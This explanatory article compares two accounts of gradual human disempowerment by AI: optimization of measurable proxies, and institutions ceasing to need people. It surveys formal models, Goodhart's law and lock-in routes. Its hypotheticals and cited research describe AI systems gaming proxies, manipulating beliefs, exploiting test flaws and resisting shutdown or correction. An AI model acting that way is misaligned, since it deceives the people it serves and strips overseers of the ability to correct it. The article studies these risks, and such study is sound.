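# Measurement gaps and the end of dependence on people as two mechanisms of AI disempowerment

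## What does it mean for people to lose influence to AI without a takeover?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), disempowerment means a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. Much of that writing describes a seizure of power, in which one or more AI systems turn on the people in charge and win. A smaller body of work describes a slower process in which no system rebels. Companies, governments and private citizens hand over work and decisions to machines that do the job faster or for less money, until little depends on people any more. The idea predates today's AI systems. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom included the gradual erosion of human potential and values in a list of existential risks.

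Two accounts explain how people could gradually lose influence to AI. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how optimization, the search through many possible actions for the one that scores best, favours what people can measure and crowds out the other things they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people to function, and that AI may end this need. The two accounts are easy to confuse because both end with people losing influence and neither requires an AI revolt.

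### Sudden takeover and slow loss

A slow loss of influence to AI may have no aggressor and no clear date. Christiano argued against the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and soon gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. In his story, people do get richer for a while, and observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. The early stages look much like companies lobbying against the public interest, and there may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues likewise assume no conspiracy among machines and no leap in their abilities. A firm automates because its competitors have, a ministry automates to save money, and a lonely person turns to an AI companion because it is always patient.

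Recent expert documents cover loss of influence both with and without an AI takeover, but they classify it differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding control and AI systems undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy and effects on jobs under systemic risks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows that people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. A driver who skids on ice, for example, loses control of the car without anyone else gaining it.

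A slow loss of influence can also turn into a sudden one. In the second part of his essay, Christiano worried that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would make themselves useful until some shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, left people unable to recover. He added that the faster AI progresses, the closer events should come to the stereotyped image of an AI catastrophe.

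Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose influence so smoothly. He objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance, open conflict and changes in how the public understands AI. This objection bears on how likely a gradual loss is and how steadily it would proceed, but it does not make the idea incoherent. Jedlička also credits these scenarios with bringing economies, politics and culture into a discussion that had centred on technology.

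### What people would lose

Disempowerment comes in two degrees. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people remain well off while their share of influence shrinks. For example, a small shareholder's stake can rise in value while her share of the vote falls because the company keeps issuing new shares to others. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures in some ways flourish with modern tools but remain marginal within modern states.

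Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs, possibly in a rich economy. Tenants face a small version of this when wealthier newcomers outbid them for every flat in town. At full scale, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might then be abundant while some necessities became unaffordable.

Neither degree follows from automation alone. A town that lets software time its traffic lights has given up decisions that few residents will miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence and lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Deciding whether this has happened, according to the paper, requires judging which forms of influence matter. A state that nobody can reverse any longer is usually called lock-in. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a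 podcast about research on AI risk, Christiano compared it to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. Past a certain point, he said, society has no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement.

"Disempowerment" also has a narrower meaning. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which a user forms false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really his own, or acts against his values. It found a severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Because the figure concerns individuals in single conversations, it is weak evidence about who controls an economy.

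### How people steer the systems they live in

A societal system is a large structure, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that shapes collective outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a cup of coffee, which relies on farmers, shippers, roasters and baristas. Most of these people never meet, and nobody designed the whole arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways in which such systems come to serve people.

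Explicit control is deliberate steering, as when voters remove a mayor, nurses go on strike, or shoppers boycott a brand. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a societal system to serve people because it cannot function without them. A factory owner in a remote town might pay for a clinic because sick workers cannot run the machines, even if he doesn't care about their health for its own sake and none of them campaigned for it. Similarly, sellers supply coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. Buying coffee can also be explicit control, if a customer chooses beans in order to support the growers. A customer who takes the nearest and cheapest cup adds to the everyday demand that guides production without any plan.

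Kulveit and colleagues claim only that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they acknowledge a history of seized property, revoked rights and murderous ideologies. They argue for a minimum level of alignment, because a system that runs on human beings eventually collapses if it fails to support their basic needs, and it leaves them some influence in the meantime.

### Proxies, and two meanings of "alignment"

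A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the thing people care about. *What failure looks like* gives the example of reported crime. A police chief may want less crime but can count only the reports, which fall both when patrols prevent burglaries and when officers make it harder to file a complaint. The measurement gap is the difference between what the proxy records and what people care about, in this case between the number of reported crimes and how safe the neighbourhood is.

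An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants. The definition goes back to Christiano (2018), *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which gives the example of a human assistant who goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her because he is trying to do what she wants. Knowing her tastes better would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition was imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and often unclear what a person wants.

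Kulveit and colleagues define alignment differently in their first footnote, as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", and they apply the term to both AI systems and whole societies. Their definition depends on results rather than on what the system is trying to do, so the assistant with the apples is aligned by Christiano's definition but not fully aligned by theirs. Christiano's definition also assumes an operator, and an economy has no operator, only millions of people whose wishes conflict.

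Much of the later confusion comes from using "alignment" for both AI systems and societies. Someone who hears that engineers have "solved alignment" may conclude that the economy will go on serving people, although the engineers may mean only that each AI system tries to do what its user wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system in it successfully pursues the goal someone gave it. An economy can also serve people without intent-aligned machines, as the coffee trade did long before any machine could try to do anything. Using "intent alignment" for AI systems and "implicit alignment" for societies helps keep the two ideas separate.

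### One city, two mechanisms

Under the measurement mechanism, organisations use increasingly powerful optimization to pursue measurable proxies, which diverge from what people want. Because this optimization outperforms human deliberation, its targets increasingly determine society's direction, and people's intentions have less influence.

Under the dependence mechanism, AI supplies the work, thought and cooperation that economies, states and cultures used to need from people. Those in charge then have less reason to serve people, and people have less they can withhold in protest.

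The measurement mechanism could operate in a city that hands its services, including its clinics, to AI. The council cares about residents' health, which is hard to measure from month to month, so it instructs the AI system to reduce waiting times. For a year or two, both health and waiting times improve. Then the system finds easier ways to shorten queues. It makes appointments briefer, steers patients with complicated illnesses to other providers, and words its messages so that people with vague symptoms decide not to book. Waiting times reach a record low while residents get sicker. The council still wants residents to be healthy and still needs them to pay taxes and staff its offices, but the good waiting times keep it from noticing that their health is getting worse.

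The same city could lose its clinics even if officials had perfect information. Suppose they know how healthy every district is and that residents want a clinic within walking distance, but automated companies pay nearly all of the city's taxes, machines run the offices and the patrols, and no employer needs a healthy workforce. The owner of a data centre would pay more for the land and electricity the clinics use, so officials close the clinics one by one, knowing the consequences. Residents can strike, but this stops nothing because nobody needs their work. They can still vote, though Kulveit and colleagues expect elections in such a state to survive in form while mattering less in practice. In this case, residents lose influence because the city no longer depends on them, even though its measurements are accurate.

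Researchers have categories for cases like these. Misalignment risk comes from AI systems that pursue something other than what the people directing them want. Misuse risk comes from people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among many actors, with no single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the case for a structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, comparing it to the study of avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by the kind of remedy that works against them. It sets structural risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly supply.

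The two mechanisms also need different remedies. If the council no longer knows how healthy residents are, an independent survey of residents, or a better target than waiting times, could rescue the clinics. Officials who have stopped needing residents would learn nothing new from the survey. A legal veto for residents over clinic closures would help in that second situation, if residents could enforce it. It would do little against misleading figures, because no clinics have closed and residents who read of record-low waiting times see no reason to use a veto.

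## How can pursuing what is measured harm what people want?

In the city whose clinics try to shorten waiting times, waits get shorter while residents get sicker. Christiano described how this could happen to a whole society in the first part of *What failure looks like*. His account starts from a limit on what people can learn by trial and error.

### Goals that trial and error can reach

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can test many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win him over. Either method can succeed because she soon finds out how Bob intends to vote. She has no such test if she wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Bob may be delighted by a false argument, and the effects of Alice's time in office will take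 years to appear. Christiano argues that the campaigner then has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well. She can still learn from data, but she needs that understanding to know what to learn from them.

Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping her find out what is true |
| Reducing her feeling of uncertainty | Increasing her knowledge |
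| Improving the life satisfaction she reports | Helping her live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing her wealth on paper | Increasing her real control over resources |

Reaching the goal on the left is often a fair sign of having reached the one on the right. For example, someone who feels less uncertain has usually learned something. The sign becomes unreliable when somebody finds a way to reach only the left-hand goal, such as by reassuring a person without telling them anything.

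Goals that are easy to measure are already easier to pursue, and institutions tend to reward them because managers need results to show by the end of the year. Christiano expects machine learning, in which AI systems improve by adjusting to data, to widen the gap because it lets an organisation search through a huge number of strategies and actions. A campaign could have an AI system write a million messages and choose the one that scores best, instead of choosing from ten slogans. The extra messages do little for a campaigner who wants Bob to reach his own conclusion, because she cannot measure which ones help him do that.

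Goals that are hard to measure could lose influence even if they become no harder to pursue. Christiano writes that people's thinking and talking about the future they want is now a powerful force that steers society. He expects this force to weaken relative to forms of reasoning improved by trial and error.

People would try to harness the new optimization by choosing proxies for what they care about, and Christiano describes how four of these might fail. Profit serves as a proxy for the value that companies deliver to consumers, until the easiest way to raise it is to manipulate customers, capture regulators or steal. Advisers trick investors who want to change the world with their money into thinking they have done so. A police force judged by the number of complaints and residents' sense of security hides its failures and coerces people who might complain. Legislators pass laws that seem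 to address real problems, and in time the public can no longer perceive the problems. Every proxy except profit depends directly on what people believe or report, so deceiving or silencing them makes it look better. This also makes it hard for the people who rely on the proxy to notice that it has failed.

In replies to comments on the essay, Christiano said that developers could probably prevent machines from killing people just because someone forgot to forbid it, for instance by selecting actions that should lead to video footage people rate as acceptable. In his story, the footage still looks fine when things have gone wrong, and the problem lies in complicated facts that people cannot follow. He also conceded that the period he describes could be brief. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the story is about what happens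 if they don't.

The essay offers a plausible story but no proof. Many organisations pursue targets for decades without causing serious harm, so we need to know under what conditions pursuing a proxy becomes harmful.

### A model of an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person gives a machine an incomplete list of the things she values. The model describes a state of the world, s, by L numbers called attributes, one for each thing she cares about, such as her health, her income or her time with friends. Her utility U(s), which expresses how good the state is for her, rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are limited, a cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and the world can only reach states in which C(s) is zero or less. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can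 take.

The person cannot change the world herself, so she gives the machine a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine then moves the world through a series of possible states, raising the proxy towards its highest attainable value, or without limit if there is none.

According to the paper's first theorem, if the world settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out has fallen to its minimum. The proof does not assume that the machine is hostile to those attributes. Suppose that time with friends, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it a little without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state was not final.

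Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that sinking to the floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem, which relies on a property called compactness, gives conditions under which it is. Compactness holds if, ignoring the floors, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have a utility of at least u is closed and bounded for every u. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or has a utility below u.

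The theorem concerns continuous, strictly increasing proxies that omit at least one attribute. According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if, for every such proxy, every attribute it omits and every level u, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough. Because u can be any number, the person can end up worse off by any amount. Choosing different attributes for the proxy does not prevent this unless she can include them all, and neither does using a different optimization algorithm.

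Diminishing returns can produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ) for attribute i. Compactness follows if the sensitivity of every attribute never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. This result also requires that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the cost of an extra unit never falls below some positive amount. For example, the first hour of exercise does a lot of good and the tenth does little, but each hour takes time from other activities.

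The paper's example is a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The user's attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

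Suppose a plain chronological feed scores 1 each on revenue and engagement quality and 7 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards its proxy, revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four score 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. In their own version of this example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimization eventually left total value lower than at the start in every case.

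### A budget of 10

In a simpler hypothetical example, a clinic splits a budget of 10 between speed, m, which it measures, and thoroughness, h, which it does not. True value is ln m + ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the last. The clinic starts with 2 on speed and 8 on thoroughness, and a manager who sees only m keeps shifting budget to speed.

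| Measured m | Unmeasured h | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Moving units to m changes true value at a rate of 1/m − 1/(10 − m), which is positive while m is below 5 and negative above it. The manager's early decisions are therefore good, and anyone who checked the proxy against real outcomes in those years would have found that it worked. Once m passes 8, the clinic is worse off than when it started. The step from 9 to 9.9 raises the measure by 10% and removes 90% of the remaining thoroughness. The negative number in the last row matters only because it is lower than the others, since zero has no special meaning on this scale.

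### When maximizing a proxy is harmless

If a law guaranteed at least 3 for thoroughness, the manager would have to stop at m = 7. True value would then be ln 7 + ln 3, or about 3.04, which is better than the 2.77 at the start. The philosopher Sven Neth uses floors like this to criticize the compactness condition in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He points out that the second theorem shows optimization would be disastrous if some floor were low enough, but the actual floors may be higher than that. In one of his examples, maximizing a proxy raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25, because the omitted feature reaches its floor before the process does net harm. If true utility starts at 6 instead, the same process lowers it to about 4.25.

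Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the clinic example, replacing ln m + ln h with the product m × h ranks every possible split in the same order. The four rows of the table then have values of 16, 25, 9 and 0.99, and value can never fall below zero, so the possibility of unlimited loss came from the logarithmic scale. The clinic still ends up worse than it began on both scales, so a good condition should depend on the ranking alone.

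Neth proposes a condition of this kind, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. The first theorem shows that omitted features fall to their floors, so under Actual Balance a proxy maximizer must eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states have some omitted feature above its floor. Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome but may still improve on the start.

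The clinic with a legal minimum of 3 satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. Neth's two measures of loss show the difference. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value that the proxy maximizer reaches, here 3.22 − 3.04, or about 0.17. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value the maximizer reaches, here 2.77 − 3.04, or about −0.27, which is a gain. The manager could do better, but the clinic's patients are still better off than before. If learning how to measure thoroughness would reduce the value by more than 0.17, the proxy would be the sensible choice.

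In some worlds, pursuing the proxy does no harm. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, that have a combined limit of 5 and a true utility of x + 2y. A unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same resources, so the best state puts everything into y, and a machine that maximizes y alone will reach it. Unlike in the clinic, the returns to y never diminish. A charity might be in a similar position if one treatment did more good per pound than anything else it could buy, at any scale.

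Stopping early can also keep a proxy harmless. The theorems describe where optimization ends up in the long run, not how fast it gets there, so a modest effort to cut waiting times may never reach the harmful range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to extend the safe period. First, if the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility rises. Second, the person can keep choosing a new proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Small steps then produce real gains, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can react. Neth replies that the second method requires her to measure every feature and how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they cannot do this.

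### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A measure can stop serving its purpose for reasons other than a shortage of resources. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. A police chief who ranks precincts by how far complaints have fallen could encounter all four.

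Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Some precincts see a large fall in complaints partly because of a lucky month, so a chief who picks the precincts with the best figures tends to pick lucky ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random error. If the goal and the error are independent and vary equally around an average of zero, a precinct that scores 10 will on average have improved by 5. The chief will be disappointed, but this form of Goodhart doesn't make anything worse, because the top-ranked precincts still tend to be better than the rest. It affects every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the similar example of a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone.

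Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed its relationship to what they want. A precinct with slightly fewer complaints than its neighbours is probably a little safer, but residents of a precinct with no complaints may have given up on the police. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the relationship can change sharply.

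Causal Goodhart results from an intervention by the person in charge. If the chief closes the desk that takes complaints, the number of complaints falls but crime stays the same, because complaints result from crime and don't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. Police officers who want promotion, for example, may record a robbery as lost property to keep crime figures low. In the classic story, which may be a legend, a colonial government in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras.

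El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. For example, when someone picks the highest-scoring option from a growing pool, the winner is probably good if huge discrepancies are extremely rare, but if they are fairly common, the winner is increasingly likely to be an option whose score is badly wrong. This matters for Christiano's argument because machine learning enlarges the pool.

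In 2022, AI systems could produce some of these effects but not others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models optimized against a learned proxy for a more reliable judge of quality. The paper gives answer length as a possible source of causal Goodhart. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a model that simply learns to write longer answers does not write better ones. The models studied were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and the paper warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

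### More capable optimizers

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system exploits a loophole in its objective, such as when a game-playing program collects points without finishing the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They also describe conditions under which reward hacking would be catastrophic.

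Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between two levels. The higher level is that of an untrained robot that moves at random and knows nothing about the world or what its designer wants. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The lower level is that of a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange everything to suit that objective, with dreadful results for people.

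They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe if the objective scores only outcomes. Designers could avoid this by conveying enough information about what they want, but the number of bits required would be impractically large. This result covers a wider range of proxies than the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because even an objective that omits nothing is dangerous if it is only approximate. The theory applies both to objectives that people write by hand and to those that a system learns from human judgements.

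According to Marklund and colleagues, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and yields valuable results. Value rises and then falls as capability increases, just as it does with m in the clinic's table. How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on its idealizations. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for an objective that never changes, whereas developers revise objectives constantly. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that learns by imitating human actions, because that agent's objective scores the actions themselves.

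### Evidence from police statistics and chatbots

Police crime figures are an example of people optimizing a measure. In 1994 New York's police department introduced CompStat, a system in which senior officers question precinct commanders about the crime figures for their areas. Retired commanders have since described pressure that led some officers to record serious offences as lesser ones. Their accounts show that officers were tempted to manipulate the figures, but not how much of the fall in recorded crime was genuine. Homicide figures are a partial check because a killing is harder to reclassify than a theft, and New York's homicides also fell steeply in the 1990s. The city's experience fits the early part of the curve, in which measure and value rise together, at least as well as it fits the later part.

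For present AI systems, user approval is an obvious proxy, and Sharma and colleagues tested how it relates to the three harms that make up situational disempowerment. Besides the sample behind their headline figure, they analysed over 500,000 conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An AI classifier rated each conversation for the three harms. On a validation set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

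Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Where there were signs that harm had already occurred, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still approved more often than average, but users who had acted or judged against their own values approved much less often. Many of the latter group's conversations contained expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Approval seems to fall only once people notice the harm, which is close to Christiano's contrast between persuading someone and helping her find the truth.

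This evidence has limits, several of which Sharma and colleagues point out. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the data come only from its product, Claude.

Approval could do more damage if developers optimized for it, so Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. Stronger selection neither substantially increased nor substantially reduced the rate of disempowering answers, which is only mildly reassuring. This particular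 model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why its scores did not reflect users' preference for disempowering answers.

Tests of AI ability are proxies too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how METR scored cheating. If a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a skill it has not shown, while counting it as a failure may hide a skill it has. The models of 2022 were too weak to game their proxy, but evaluators can no longer assume that models are.

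None of these cases is yet a loss of influence, even where value falls while the measure rises, because people still control the systems that serve them badly. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model who updates her proxy can also switch the machine off. A mayor can tell the police to report different figures, and a user whom a chatbot has misled can close the chat. People lose influence only if they fail to change the measure before the arrangement is locked in.

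## Why would people not correct the measures in time?

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that for a while people will notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it and forbid the worst abuses. If a city's clinics turned sick people away to shorten queues, the city could measure something other than queue length the next year. But once the systems grow too complex for people to work out the repairs themselves, people have to find repairs by trial and error, which means scoring each one against something measurable, perhaps over a longer period. Some countries may try to slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually the combined optimization of millions of systems works against any large reform.

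Christiano gives this step only a few sentences, although much depends on it. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) therefore asked what could make the situation permanent, and he called the essay his best guess.

### Five routes to lock-in

Clarke starts from a world in which nobody has solved intent alignment and AI systems run a very large part of the economy. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity then lead people to rely more and more on systems that pursue simple proxies, even though some can see the harm coming. People's dependence on the AI systems and the systems' opposition make the situation permanent.

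Short-term incentives create a collective action problem, in which each actor does best by continuing something that harms them all. Suppose ten towns run clinics with AI systems that shorten queues by steering difficult patients to other towns. Each town that does this saves 3 units of money but does 1 unit of harm to health in every town, including its own. If all ten do it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have 0 if none did. A town that stops alone ends up with −9, because it gives up the 3 and is still harmed by the other nine. An agreement among all ten to stop would help everyone, but any town that secretly broke it would gain 2.

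Clarke's example is software that predicts where crime will happen. A police chief may realise that it treats people of colour unfairly and still keep it, because reported crime might rise without it, which could damage her career. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned this example in a comment. He was not sure that people who considered the long-term effects would prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias to using the software. Clarke accepted the point, but added that using such software now could entrench it or set a precedent for more capable systems.

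Regulatory capture occurs when people who profit from the AI systems use their influence to block limits on those systems. Clarke cites Facebook, which he says spent $17 million lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to introduce new rules in 2019. The police chief might welcome a rule that bound every department, but a company in this position would lose from the rule itself.

Christiano expects people to disagree in good faith about whether things are going well while they are still getting richer. A defender of the clinics can point to shorter queues and higher reported satisfaction, while a critic may have only a vague sense that life is worse than it could be. Clarke notes that this disagreement also makes collective action harder, since people who disagree about how serious a problem is rarely agree to pay for a solution.

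Clarke explains dependency with a thought experiment in which researchers discover that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. He expects people to look for ways to modify the grid and for mistakes in the research, but not to give up electricity. Doing without AI could be just as disruptive. People would also lose the skills to take over again, because a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would probably close most medical and law schools to save money. Clarke's dependency is people's need for AI, which differs from the dependence mechanism, in which institutions no longer need people.

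AI systems can quietly oppose correction by manipulating people's beliefs, which Christiano expects from systems scored on what people report. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that recommender systems make people's views more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. AI systems can also openly resist being switched off or given new goals, since either would lower their scores.

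How far AI systems could go to resist correction depends on how general they are. According to Clarke, a police system with limited resources, built to minimize complaints by the end of each day, would not run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, but it might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders or cut funding for research into better goals.

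Shah thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three mattered less. This may be because a scandal or a new government can still change the rules for clinics if towns are merely slow to agree, but that becomes much harder once no doctors remain or the systems can block the change.

### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looks for signs of these routes in three historical cases:

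| Case | Routes that Clarke identifies |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Short-term incentives, regulatory capture, ambiguity |
| The agricultural revolution | Short-term incentives, dependency |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Short-term incentives, ambiguity, opposition |

Climate change shows how delay can last until some damage is irreversible. An electricity company that gave up fossil fuels on its own would have lost business to competitors, and Clarke reports that five large oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010. But the damage is permanent because of physical changes to the climate, so the case is weak evidence about whether people could replace a bad proxy.

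Farming may have made life worse for thousands of years by spreading epidemics, increasing physical strain and narrowing people's diets, though scholars dispute some of the evidence about diet. Farming communities still grew larger than hunter-gatherer groups and displaced them. After several generations, a farming community had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost many of the skills.

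Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Christiano's story. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Short-term incentives drove the early stages, when Māori tribes traded land for guns and metal tools. A tribe without guns risked devastation in the Musket Wars, so each tribe was better off trading. But the tribes were collectively worse off, because more settlers could arrive to farm the land and the British paid very little for it. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

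The early signs in this case were also ambiguous. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade at first made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, although they knew it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they opposed Māori attempts to keep or regain control. They broke agreements about the use of purchased land, confiscated more land under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the New Zealand Wars.

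Clarke does not say that regulatory capture or dependency played a part. Some tribes may have come to rely on guns, but mainly because rival tribes had them, which is again a short-term incentive. The case is a good example of how a group can lose its influence through a series of trades that each made sense at the time. It is less helpful for understanding proxies, because the British were a rival group with their own aims and an army, not a tool that the Māori had built and given the wrong goal. The British kept the Māori from reversing the earlier trades largely by force.

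Clarke describes the precedents as far from decisive and recommends looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. New York's crime statistics may be one, since the officers who manipulated them were eventually caught. Clarke worries that manipulation by AI systems would be harder to detect because people can't easily see how the systems reach decisions. Shah replied that people are even harder to inspect than AI systems, so replacing employees one at a time need not make an institution more opaque, though he agreed that replacing the whole institution with a single system probably would. Another commenter pointed out that you can at least ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

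Clarke was also unsure whether rapid change would help. If the harm appears quickly, people are more likely to notice it and act together, but they have less time before the damage is permanent. He thought faster progress was perhaps worse on balance, because institutions respond slowly even when they take a problem seriously.

### Would people keep a failing proxy?

At the end of 2019, a forum user called Grue_Slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*. One is that people usually try new tools on many problems and stop using them where they don't work. Grue_Slinky's example is the simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s to find the best solution to certain problems with many constraints. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons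 of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

One commenter replied that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas the AI systems in Christiano's story act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another thought that the story applies only once AI is responsible for perhaps 90 per cent of the economy, which has no historical precedent. Dantzig could also easily reject the vinegar because the menu was obviously absurd. A clinic gets no such warning when a patient reads a soothing message and decides not to see a doctor.

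Grue_Slinky also pointed out that machine learning was already in wide use and had produced no clear sign of the predicted harm. A commenter suggested that unfair algorithms were an early sign, because developers cannot directly measure fairness. The user ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed are better evidence that measures and value can diverge, but they are not evidence that people will be unable to correct the measures.

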